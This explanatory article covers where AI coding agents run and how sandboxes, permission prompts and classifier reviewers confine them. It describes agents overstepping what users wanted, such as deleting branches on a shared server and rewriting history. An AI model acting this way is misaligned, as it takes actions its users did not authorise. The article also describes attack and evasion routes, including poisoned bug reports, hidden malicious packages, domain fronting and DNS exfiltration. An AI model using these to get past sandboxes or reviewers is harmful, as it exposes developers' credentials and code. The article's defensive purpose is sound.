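# Trusted and Untrusted Execution in Developer Environments That Run AI Coding Agents

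## What trusted and untrusted mean when an agent runs code

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. An agent's execution context is the machine where its commands run, together with the files, network and credentials those commands can reach. The machine may be the developer's own laptop or a short-lived one in a data centre. The choice matters because an agent runs code from many authors, some of them unknown to the developer, and a developer's machine usually holds credentials for much more than the current project.

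### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent on her laptop to fix a bug that a stranger reported in her company's public issue tracker. The agent starts by reading the report. It hasn't run any outside code yet, but the stranger's words are now part of the text the model uses to produce its next command.

Then the agent opens and edits source files. The code running at this point is the agent and ordinary command-line tools. They all run under the developer's user account, which does not confine them to the project folder. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, which describes attacks the company's researchers presented in August 2025, starts from the fact that such agents act with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user.

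The fix needs a library, so the agent installs a package from a public registry. Some package formats let the author include a script that runs during installation, so anyone who wrote the package or its dependencies may now have code running with the developer's authority. Next, the agent runs the tests, which execute the company's code, the new package and the lines the model just wrote, again under the developer's account. Finally, the agent opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) using the developer's login to the code host. In many companies, a build server then runs the proposed code with its own credentials.

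By the end, a stranger, several package authors, the model and the company's programmers have all supplied code that ran or input that influenced what ran. On the laptop, all of that code ran with one person's authority.

NVIDIA's researchers demonstrated this failure using a mock library, where they planted a bug report whose suggested command fetched hostile code. A demonstration agent from Anthropic ran the command. Cursor, given the same report, warned the user and refused. The researchers then hid the hostile code in a package and opened a pull request that added the package as a dependency. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, the safeguard that had caught the plain-text command missed the hidden code. Cursor installed the dependencies to test the change, which gave the attackers control of the machine. Products have changed since then, but installing a dependency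 to test a change is still ordinary work.

### Relied upon, or assumed hostile

Security engineers call a component trusted if a system has to rely on it to stay secure, whereas in everyday English the word means that the component is good. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the technical meaning to early computer security and summarizes it as "trusted components are those that can hurt you". In the 1980s, engineers used a separate word, "trustworthy", for components that came with evidence that they would not fail.

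A trusted context is one that others rely on, whether or not it deserves that reliance, so its compromise harms them. An untrusted context is one whose owners plan on the assumption that anything running in it may be hostile. Calling it untrusted does not mean they have found it untrustworthy. Gollmann warns that people read a restriction on access as a sign of distrust when it may only reflect what the job requires.

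By these definitions, the laptop in the example is a trusted context that runs untrusted code. Colleagues and customers depend on what it pushes to the repository, and it also executes whatever a package author put in an installation script. Most disagreement about where agents should run is about how to separate those two roles, or whether combining them is acceptable.

The model itself can also be treated as untrusted. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a user of an operating system, whose every request needs checking, and the agent's surrounding software to the kernel, the core of the system that does the checking. In the four agents they tested, trusted and untrusted text went into the same model context, and the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text.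 These agents were extensible personal assistants. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents as more tightly controlled, which is a fair description of a hosted coding service but fits less well an agent that runs commands on a laptop without asking, as Cursor did in NVIDIA's test.

Hardware "trusted execution environments" protect a program from its host. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines them as environments that give some assurance that outsiders, including the host's operating system and administrators, cannot view or alter the data inside or alter the code. A sandbox for an agent has a different main purpose, which is to protect the host from the program running in it.

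### What a developer's laptop holds

Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* lists credential files to remove before giving an agent even read-only access to a directory. That list, plus SSH keys and browser sessions, is a reasonable inventory of the credentials on a developer's laptop.

| Secret | Where it usually sits | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | `~/.ssh` | Servers and code repositories |
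| Git passwords and tokens | `~/.git-credentials`, in plain text | Repositories, including private ones |
| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.azure/`, Google Cloud's default credentials file | The company's servers, storage and databases |
| Kubernetes credentials | `~/.kube/config` | The clusters of machines that run the company's services |
| Registry tokens | `.npmrc`, `.pypirc`, `~/.docker/config.json` | Package and image registries, sometimes with the right to publish |
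| Project secrets | `.env` files | Outside services and databases |
| Other private keys | `.pem` and `.key` files | Whatever the key signs or unlocks |
| Browser sessions | The browser's profile folder | Sites where the developer is already logged in |

Some of these are more dangerous to lose than they look. A registry token with publishing rights lets a thief send a malicious release to everyone who installs the developer's packages, including people outside the company. A stolen browser session can let a thief into an account without the password or second factor. `.env` files usually sit inside the project folder, so confining an agent to that folder does not keep it away from them.

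### Four older ideas

Researchers described the main difficulties between the 1970s and the early 2000s, with compilers and time-shared computers in mind.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that its user exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it gives the file's name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues explain that permissions attach to user accounts rather than individual processes because administrators can keep a list of people up to date but can hardly do the same for every running process. An agent launched from a developer's terminal therefore starts with all of the developer's permissions, including access to any secret keys the account can read.

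Least privilege is the obvious answer, but it is hard to apply to agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's section *Basic Principles of Information Protection* gives three reasons for the rule: it limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse, and helps designers decide where to put firewalls. With an agent, nobody knows the necessary privileges beforehand because the model picks its commands as it goes. The same request may need two files one day and a new compiler the next, so it is tempting to grant everything.

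Three more principles from that list are relevant to agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so a mistake in the rules tends to show up as a refusal that someone notices. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough to use that people will apply it routinely and correctly.

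*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses a different problem, that a program may leak the data a customer gives it. Even if the program can access nothing except that data, it may pass the data to whoever wrote it. A leak will generally leave no sign, unlike poor work, which shows up in wrong answers. Lampson listed several ways to leak data, including files, messages, the bill for the service, which the program's author must see anyway, and covert channels such as variations in the load on the machine. Total isolation would stop the leaks, but he thought it quite impractical because a useful program has to call other programs. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

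The problem is severe for a coding agent because its ordinary work consists of calling other programs, and its legitimate channels can carry far more data than a bill. A pull request or a request to a package registry can contain a stolen key. A limit that covers only the agent's file-editing tool, and not the installer or test runner that the agent starts, violates the transitivity rule.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records. The compiler's code had been correct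 when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argued that the compiler had two sources of authority, its user's and its own, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that the compiler would write to the user's file with only the user's authority.

An agent is a deputy of this kind. It has the developer's authority and reads text from strangers, so it can end up using that authority on the strangers' behalf.

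### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which Claude Code might incorporate into its actions in ways the operator did not expect. Simon Willison, the programmer and writer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into saying something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the one misbehaving.

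The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the supplied data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule one out.

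David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The programmers of Hardy's compiler knew which purpose each write served but had no way to express it, so a better mechanism could solve the problem. With a model, it is unclear whose instruction it is following in the first place.

He recommends ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the bug-fix example, this leaves the agent with nearly everything it needs if the code is public, because a stranger can already copy a public repository, run it on his own machine and propose a change. If the code is private, the rule prevents the agent from doing the job, because the agent needs to read the source and the stranger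 who wrote the bug report has no right to.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler test for that harder case. An agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls the content can then have the agent fetch the private data and send it out. One connector between agents and the code host GitHub provided all three, because it could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests. Willison criticises filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security; an attacker can rephrase and try again.

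The agent on the laptop has the full trifecta as soon as it reads the bug report. Removing any one element blocks this kind of theft, which makes the test very useful for design, but the test covers only theft. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification and the denial of its use. An agent with no private data can still cause the last two by writing a flaw into the product or deleting a week's work.

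### Four places to run an agent

By default, an agent runs on the developer's laptop, where the files and tools are already in place and it starts in seconds. The account it runs under can also access everything in the inventory above.

A laptop pool is a group of company laptops under one security policy. Administrators can set the agent's permission rules centrally, so a careless developer cannot loosen them alone. Each laptop still holds its user's secrets, and a gap in the shared policy affects every laptop.

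A cloud workstation is a company-managed remote machine that a developer uses over days or months. It can keep the agent away from personal files and the laptop's browser. But credentials tend to accumulate on it over that time, as they do on a laptop, and it may come with a cloud identity that any program on it can use.

A remote sandbox is used for a single task, and then the operator destroys it. It may be a container, which shares the host's kernel, or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Anthropic gives a boot time under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, so starting a new one for each task is practical. Destroying the sandbox removes anything malicious left in it but cannot retrieve data that has already been sent out.

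### Two directions of harm

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for agents on Apple computers, distinguishes two boundaries. The south boundary, between the sandbox and its host, protects the host from malware and prevents its unshared files from being read, edited or deleted. The north boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine, protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and outside parties from attack by the agent. Hostile material can also enter the sandbox across this boundary.

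Isolating an agent's execution context from the host machine (the south boundary) does not control what leaves over the network (the north boundary). An agent in a flawless virtual machine can't harm the laptop, but if it has a copy of the company's source code and an open internet connection, it can still leak the code. Securing the north boundary requires egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses the context may contact, and care about which data and keys go into the context.

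Prasakis also treats the agent as fully hostile inside the sandbox, regardless of why it might cause harm. A planted instruction, a malicious package and a mistake by the model can all result in the same folder being deleted, and a boundary that depended on telling these causes apart would be weaker.

### Four views of where the line belongs

Engineers and vendors put the boundary between trusted and untrusted execution in different places. Some treat the laptop as trusted and rely on a person to approve the agent's risky actions. Others divide the laptop, using an enforced limit to separate the agent from the developer's secrets. A third group would run agents on separate machines, where an attacker who got in would find little worth stealing. A fourth is less concerned with the machine and keeps credentials out of every place where an agent runs, for instance by using a credential proxy,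 a service outside the agent's execution environment that adds the secret to each request.

A company can easily combine these approaches, for example by running its agent in a remote sandbox behind a credential proxy and having a person approve the merge. Anthropic's guide covers permission prompts, a local sandbox, virtual machines, cloud deployments and credential proxies. It leaves the choice to the reader because a single developer on a laptop has different requirements from a company that processes many customers' data.

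## The view that a developer's laptop can stay trusted if a person approves

On this view, the agent runs on the developer's laptop under her own account, and she stops it when it proposes something dangerous. Claude Code worked this way by default until Anthropic began changing the default in August 2026, and it still offers this approach as Manual mode.

The laptop already has the compiler, test data, unfinished changes and logins that the job needs. On any other machine, somebody has to supply these again. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that uncommitted changes, editor state and extension tools do not move automatically into its cloud sessions. Restricting what runs on the laptop also takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs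 the network or the host breaks the isolation.

A person can also settle questions that a technical limit cannot. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. A rule about files and network addresses would allow or block wanted and unwanted deletions alike, since both send the same command to the same server with the same credential. Hardy's compiler had no way to indicate whose purpose a write served, and a developer who approves an action supplies that information.

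She is also accountable for a command she approves, much as she would be for one she typed. Her employer granted her account permissions because it relies on her judgement. If the agent does only what she allows, it has no authority that she lacked.

Finally, developers have long run a project's code just by opening it in a development tool. Daniel Imms, who works on Microsoft's code editor VS Code, made this point in an online argument that Visual Studio Magazine reported in February 2026 in *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*. He wrote that the editor and its extensions "can execute code based on files within the folder" to provide autocomplete, compilation, tests and agents. If he is right, a developer who trusts a project has already agreed to let its code run, so using an agent there requires no new decision about trust.

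### Trusting a folder

VS Code handles that decision through a feature called Workspace Trust. An untrusted folder opens in Restricted Mode, where the developer can read and edit files but the editor tries not to run anything the folder supplies. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* lists what the mode disables or limits:

- AI agents, because any file could enter the model's context and carry a prompt injection.
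- The terminal, because a shell may run scripts or load `.env` files from the folder when it starts.
- Tasks, which are commands defined in the repository, so a malicious one reaches everyone who clones it.
- Debugging, which launches programs.
- Workspace settings that could make the editor run a malicious program, for example in place of a code checker.
- Extensions whose authors have not declared support for the mode.

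A malicious extension can ignore workspace trust restrictions, so Microsoft advises installing extensions only from publishers the developer trusts. When a developer trusts a folder, she also trusts everything inside it, including any repository she later clones there. The project's MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, can then start without another prompt.

Imms joined an argument about attackers who abused this step. In January 2026, security researchers at Jamf Threat Labs described malicious repositories that victims opened, often believing they were part of a job application. If the victim trusted the folder, VS Code processed a task file that could run the attackers' commands. Imms replied that Workspace Trust "is literally the protection here which is being circumvented". His team planned to change the default for automatic tasks, but he didn't think this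 would protect someone who trusts a malicious folder, because extensions can also run the folder's code. He wrote that at some point "it's really on the user to not dismiss the giant modal security warning".

Other participants said that people click through such warnings and often open an unfamiliar folder only to read a log or make a quick edit. Imms accepted the point about quick edits and suggested opening temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking, but he highly doubted that VS Code would ever open everything that way. Within months, VS Code began opening new folders in Restricted Mode with a banner and no dialog, a change that GitHub (2026) lists among the June 2026 releases. Windows with no folder open still start trusted, as do connections to some managed environments such as GitHub's Codespaces.

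The change strengthens Imms's argument. Hurried developers used to dismiss the dialog by granting trust, but if they ignore the banner, the folder stays restricted. Trusting a folder is now more likely to be a deliberate choice.

Cursor, an editor built on VS Code, ships with Workspace Trust off. Cursor's *Agent Security* says this is because Restricted Mode "breaks AI features", and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. Cursor had said in October 2025 that the mode breaks the features people typically use the product for. That is true, since the mode is partly meant to disable agents. But with Workspace Trust off, a developer must judge a repository before she opens it in Cursor, and she may be opening it to find out what it contains. Companies can turn Workspace Trust on for all their laptops through device management.

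### Approving an action

Once an agent is allowed to run in a folder, its permission settings determine which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt. The "accept edits" mode also allows file edits and simple file commands inside the project. Plan mode lets the agent explore but normally blocks edits until the developer approves a plan. Auto mode replaces most prompts with checks by a second model. "Don't ask" mode runs only what the developer has approved beforehand and refuses the rest, which suits scripts. `bypassPermissions` mode runs almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

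Claude Code and Cursor both offer a dangerous setting that lets the agent act without permission prompts, and both leave responsibility with the person who selects it. In Claude Code, a developer can put a terminal session into auto or bypass mode, but a repository's own settings file cannot, so a hostile project can't loosen the controls that way. The first time the developer starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If she declines, Claude Code exits. If she accepts, it saves her answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. Cursor's equivalent, "Run Everything", is for users who "accept the risk and want zero prompts", according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

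OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode, which the operating system enforces, limits what commands can access. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex asks before going beyond the sandbox, such as to edit a file outside the project or use the network. Under `untrusted`, it automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. A `granular` policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the other requests. The `never` policy removes the prompts but leaves the chosen sandbox in place. With the usual settings, Codex therefore runs ordinary tests without asking, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode would normally ask first.

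The defaults have changed quickly. The Codex row below gives the position in June 2026, and the others are current to November or December.

| Tool | Default | What still reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, new folder | Restricted Mode, with agents disabled | The decision to trust the folder |
| Claude Code, interactive session | Auto mode | Actions she has marked "ask", the first file read outside the project, and prompts after repeated blocks |
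| Codex, version-controlled folder | Sandboxed work in the project, with `on-request` approvals | Edits outside the project and commands that need the network |
| Cursor | Auto-review, the recommended setting since 29 May 2026 | Blocked calls that the agent still wants to make, and some protected actions such as deleting files |

Cursor still states in its general security guidance that terminal commands need approval by default, which does not match Auto-review. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users a week before it introduced Auto-review, although they can get the same effect with an empty allowlist. Of the three agents, only Codex sends its ordinary approval requests to a person by default.

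### When a model answers the prompt

Vendors made this change because they concluded that frequent prompts make people less careful. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, argue that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, add that frustrated Codex users turn off the limits or write rules that are far too broad. Within OpenAI, they found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with `python`, which amounts to approving any program.

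Codex's optional auto-review sends eligible requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this grants no new permissions, because the first agent stays in the same sandbox. The reviewer receives the request and a compact transcript, which includes tool outputs but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It checks for attempts to send out private data, search for credentials, weaken security or cause irreversible damage. The policy requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk actions and forbids critical-risk ones. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

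Claude Code's auto mode does not depend on a sandbox, so its reviewing model, the classifier, has more to check. The developer's own rules apply first. Reads and edits inside the project then mostly go ahead, except for changes to sensitive files such as Git's configuration, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists many actions that the classifier blocks by default, including running code directly from the internet and merging a pull request that no human has approved. The defaults allow the agent to install dependencies that the project declares and to push to the repository's main branch.

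Anthropic gives its classifier less to read than OpenAI gives its reviewer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic's engineers left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because hostile text enters through them. In the bug-fix example, the classifier would not receive the stranger's report. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it is trying to cancel. The classifier also receives `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction file that a repository can include, so a hostile project may still be able to influence it. A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them.

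Cursor's classifier handles calls that are not on the allowlist and cannot run in its sandbox. It uses small models and can read files on the laptop, such as the script that a command would run, to judge a call.

If the reviewer returns no verdict, Codex and Claude Code both refuse the action, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the action does not run and the agent carries on. Codex ends the current turn after three consecutive refusals, or ten in the last fifty reviews. In Cursor, the agent can try another approach or ask the developer about the blocked call. The few classifier prompts the developer sees are therefore for actions that a reviewer has already refused, which is a reason to read them closely.

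A wrong approval is worse than a missing verdict because nothing reveals it. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly stopped only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of such overreach, and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data. Testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox.

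Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts by Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was still only 0.09 per cent. Most of the resistance evidently came from the models themselves, so the test shows little about how well the classifier works.

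Neither company relies on its reviewer alone. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its guidance on isolation calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". OpenAI combines auto-review with a compulsory sandbox and a managed network policy for its own staff, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

### What the user is agreeing to

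A developer's approval can justify running an action on a trusted laptop only if the prompt describes the action accurately, she reads the prompt, and the project deserves the trust she has given it.

Even an honest prompt is hard to make accurate. The trust dialog that Imms defended warned that VS Code "may" execute files in the folder. One critic thought this read like boilerplate, but Imms answered that "may" was correct because the core editor has no information about what extensions will do. His team had considered giving more detail and decided it would be too much to take in. A prompt for a single command is more specific, but it may show a request to install a package without showing what the package's installation script does. Microsoft tells developers to check the commands, paths and addresses rather than rely on the agent's explanation. Even a path can mislead, since a symbolic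 link in the project may point to a file elsewhere. Claude Code checks where such links lead before it approves a write automatically, and attacks such as GhostApproval target the approval step itself.

Whether people read the prompts is a separate problem. Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 per cent of what it receives. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when the question seems worth considering. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding study in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about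 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a developer protecting her own laptop might do better, but the decline fits the vendors' account of fatigue.

Many users have also stopped answering prompts individually. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These users chose to allow commands before they knew which ones the agent would run.

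The last question is whether the project deserves trust. Imms keeps repositories he considers safe in one trusted folder and puts unfamiliar ones in another, where he decides case by case. This helps with a stranger's repository, although he pointed out that inspecting one is harder than it used to be, because the only malicious content may now be a prompt injection hidden in a text file. It helps much less in the bug-fix example, where the developer has good reason to trust the folder because it holds her own company's code. The stranger's report and the package that the agent goes on to install both come from outside that folder. Whoever reviews the agent's commands has to catch both problems, and the command to install a malicious package can look exactly like the command to install a safe one.

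## The view that the laptop should be divided

On this view, the agent stays on the laptop, which remains a trusted context, but its commands run in an untrusted zone where the operating system blocks access to most of what the developer's account can reach. The operating system can limit even an installation script that neither a person nor a reviewing model could judge from the command, because the script has to go through the system to open any file or make any connection.

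Under this arrangement, the agent can still use the laptop's files and tools, and it interrupts the developer less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. Most of the remaining prompts are requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, and these deserve the developer's attention. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the developer no longer has to rely on the agent's intentions alone, because the system enforces limits on what the agent can do.

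Checking a command before it starts is much weaker. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, advice from NVIDIA's AI Red Team (security staff who attack AI systems to find weaknesses), points out that an agent can no longer monitor a command once control passes to another process. Attackers exploit this by calling a restricted tool through a permitted one. An operating-system limit applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires.

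### Confining a command on macOS and Linux

On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. Codex generates a set of rules called a Seatbelt profile and launches the command under it. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the profile denies everything by default, then permits terminals, basic system calls, and writing to specific folders. If the profile contains no network permissions, the command cannot access the network. If the developer has configured a proxy, the profile allows connections to the proxy's ports on the laptop and blocks other outside traffic.

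On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command in new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the file system or the network. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's setup, which mounts the entire disk read-only and then mounts the permitted folders over it as writable. A separate network namespace leaves the command with no outside connection, and a separate process namespace hides the developer's other programs.

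Seccomp, a Linux kernel feature, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel to do things like open a file or start a process. Codex combines it with bubblewrap by default. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. These sockets are a risk because Docker, the widely used container software, accepts commands over one. A command that can reach Docker's socket effectively has access to the whole laptop, regardless of the file rules.

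*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes a similar approach on Linux without needing administrator rights. It compiles fixed rules into limits that the kernel enforces, and a small supervisor program handles the decisions that depend on what a command does as it runs. Sandlock can filter individual web requests and reverse a command's changes to files.

All of these limits are light because the sandboxed command uses the laptop's own kernel. A flaw in that kernel could therefore let the command escape.

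### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows

Windows has no ready-made feature that does the same job. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, its Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent unrestricted access. The team considered three Windows features and rejected them all:

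- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need. Codex may start shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else a task requires.
- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop. Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include the feature.
- Integrity levels stop a low-integrity process from changing ordinary files. To let Codex edit a project this way, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low-integrity, which would have opened it to every other low-integrity process on the machine.

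The team's first design gave the sandbox an artificial identity with permission to write in the project folder. Windows then allowed a write only if both the developer's account and the artificial identity had permission. This limited file changes without requiring administrator rights, but the network limits were weak. The team set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and put dummy SSH programs ahead of the real ones. Hostile code could bypass both measures by opening a connection directly, and so could a harmless program that did its own networking.

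Windows Firewall could block the traffic properly, but its rules could not single out the sandboxed commands. A rule for the developer's account would have blocked her own programs' traffic too, and a rule for Python would have affected every Python program she ran. OpenAI therefore created two extra Windows accounts, one with a firewall block and one without, and ran the agent's commands under them. This "elevated" design, which InfoQ (2026) described in June, needs an administrator's permission during setup. The first design remains available as a fallback.

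The new accounts kept the agent's commands from reading most of the developer's files, which a coding agent can usually read, because one Windows user can't read another's profile folder by default. OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the developer can, so it added a setup step that grants the sandbox accounts access to her profile. Without that step, Windows would have kept many of her secrets from the agent.

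### One command through the sandbox

Suppose the developer in the bug-fix example has turned on Claude Code's shell sandbox, which is off by default, and the agent runs `npm install` on a Linux laptop. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code starts the command without asking her if the sandbox is in auto-allow mode. The sandbox's limits also apply to the package's installation script and anything that script starts.

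The command can read almost the entire computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`. It also receives the environment variables of the process that started it, which may include credentials. The developer can protect those files with a rule that denies reads in her home folder except in the project. A separate setting strips Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment.

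By default, sandboxed code may write only in the project folder. If an installation script tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc` so that it runs again whenever the developer opens a terminal, the write fails. The developer can allow extra folders for tools that have good reasons to write elsewhere.

The command has no direct route to the internet. A relay carries its traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested hostname against an allowlist. The list starts empty, so Claude Code asks the developer about the package registry the first time. If she agrees, the registry is added to the list and the download goes ahead. If the installation script then tries to send her keys to another server, Claude Code asks again. She is much more likely to spot the attempted theft from this prompt than from the original command, because the prompt shows an address that the installation has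 no obvious reason to contact. A company can also set the proxy to refuse every host outside a central list without asking anyone.

If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, which requires approval through the ordinary permission process. Administrators can disable this option. Some tools, including Docker, cannot run inside the sandbox, and Anthropic tells developers to list them as exceptions.

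Codex treats the same installation differently. The command can read almost any file and write to the project and temporary folders, but it has no network access, so the download fails and Codex asks for approval. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that approved escalations are not subject to the limits in a permission profile, Codex's newer way of setting file and network rules. By approving the download, the developer may therefore let the installation script run outside the sandbox.

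She would do better to give sandboxed commands access only to the registry. This requires turning on both the network and the proxy, and it is easy to stop after turning on the network. OpenAI explains that turning on the network without the proxy allows unrestricted outbound connections.

Permission profiles, which are still in beta, can also deny access to `.env` files inside the project. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to find the matching files before the sandbox starts. If the developer limits that search to three levels of folders, it will miss any `.env` file in a deeper folder.

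### Why file and network limits need each other

By default, both agents let sandboxed commands read the developer's SSH keys, so only the network limit prevents a hostile command from sending them out. The command still has two elements of Willison's trifecta, private data and untrusted content. The sandbox removes the third, the ability to send data out, but the developer restores it if she allows too many domains.

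The network limit depends in turn on the file limit. A command that can write outside the project could replace a program that the developer later runs from her own terminal, where no proxy restricts its network access. Anthropic therefore advises checking how each exception to one limit affects the other. For example, a writable folder that contains programs can make a careful list of allowed domains ineffective.

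Even a short allowlist has limits, because Claude Code's built-in proxy decides by the hostname that the command supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. If the developer allows `github.com` so that the agent can download a library, the proxy can't distinguish that download from an upload of her company's source code to an attacker's repository. The proxy also can't verify where a request ends up. In a technique called domain fronting, a program gives a permitted hostname on the outside of an encrypted connection and a different one inside. A hosting provider that serves both sites may deliver the request to the second.

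A company can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects the traffic. It then has to configure the sandboxed programs to trust the proxy's certificate, and someone still has to write rules that distinguish legitimate uploads from theft.

The domain name system, which translates hostnames into numerical addresses, creates two further gaps. An attacker who owns a permitted domain can point it at a machine on the company's internal network. Codex looks up each hostname and blocks those that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. A lookup can also carry stolen data in the hostname itself, so NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated servers.

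None of these controls affects what the agent sends to its model. Anthropic notes that the developer's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

### What runs outside the limit

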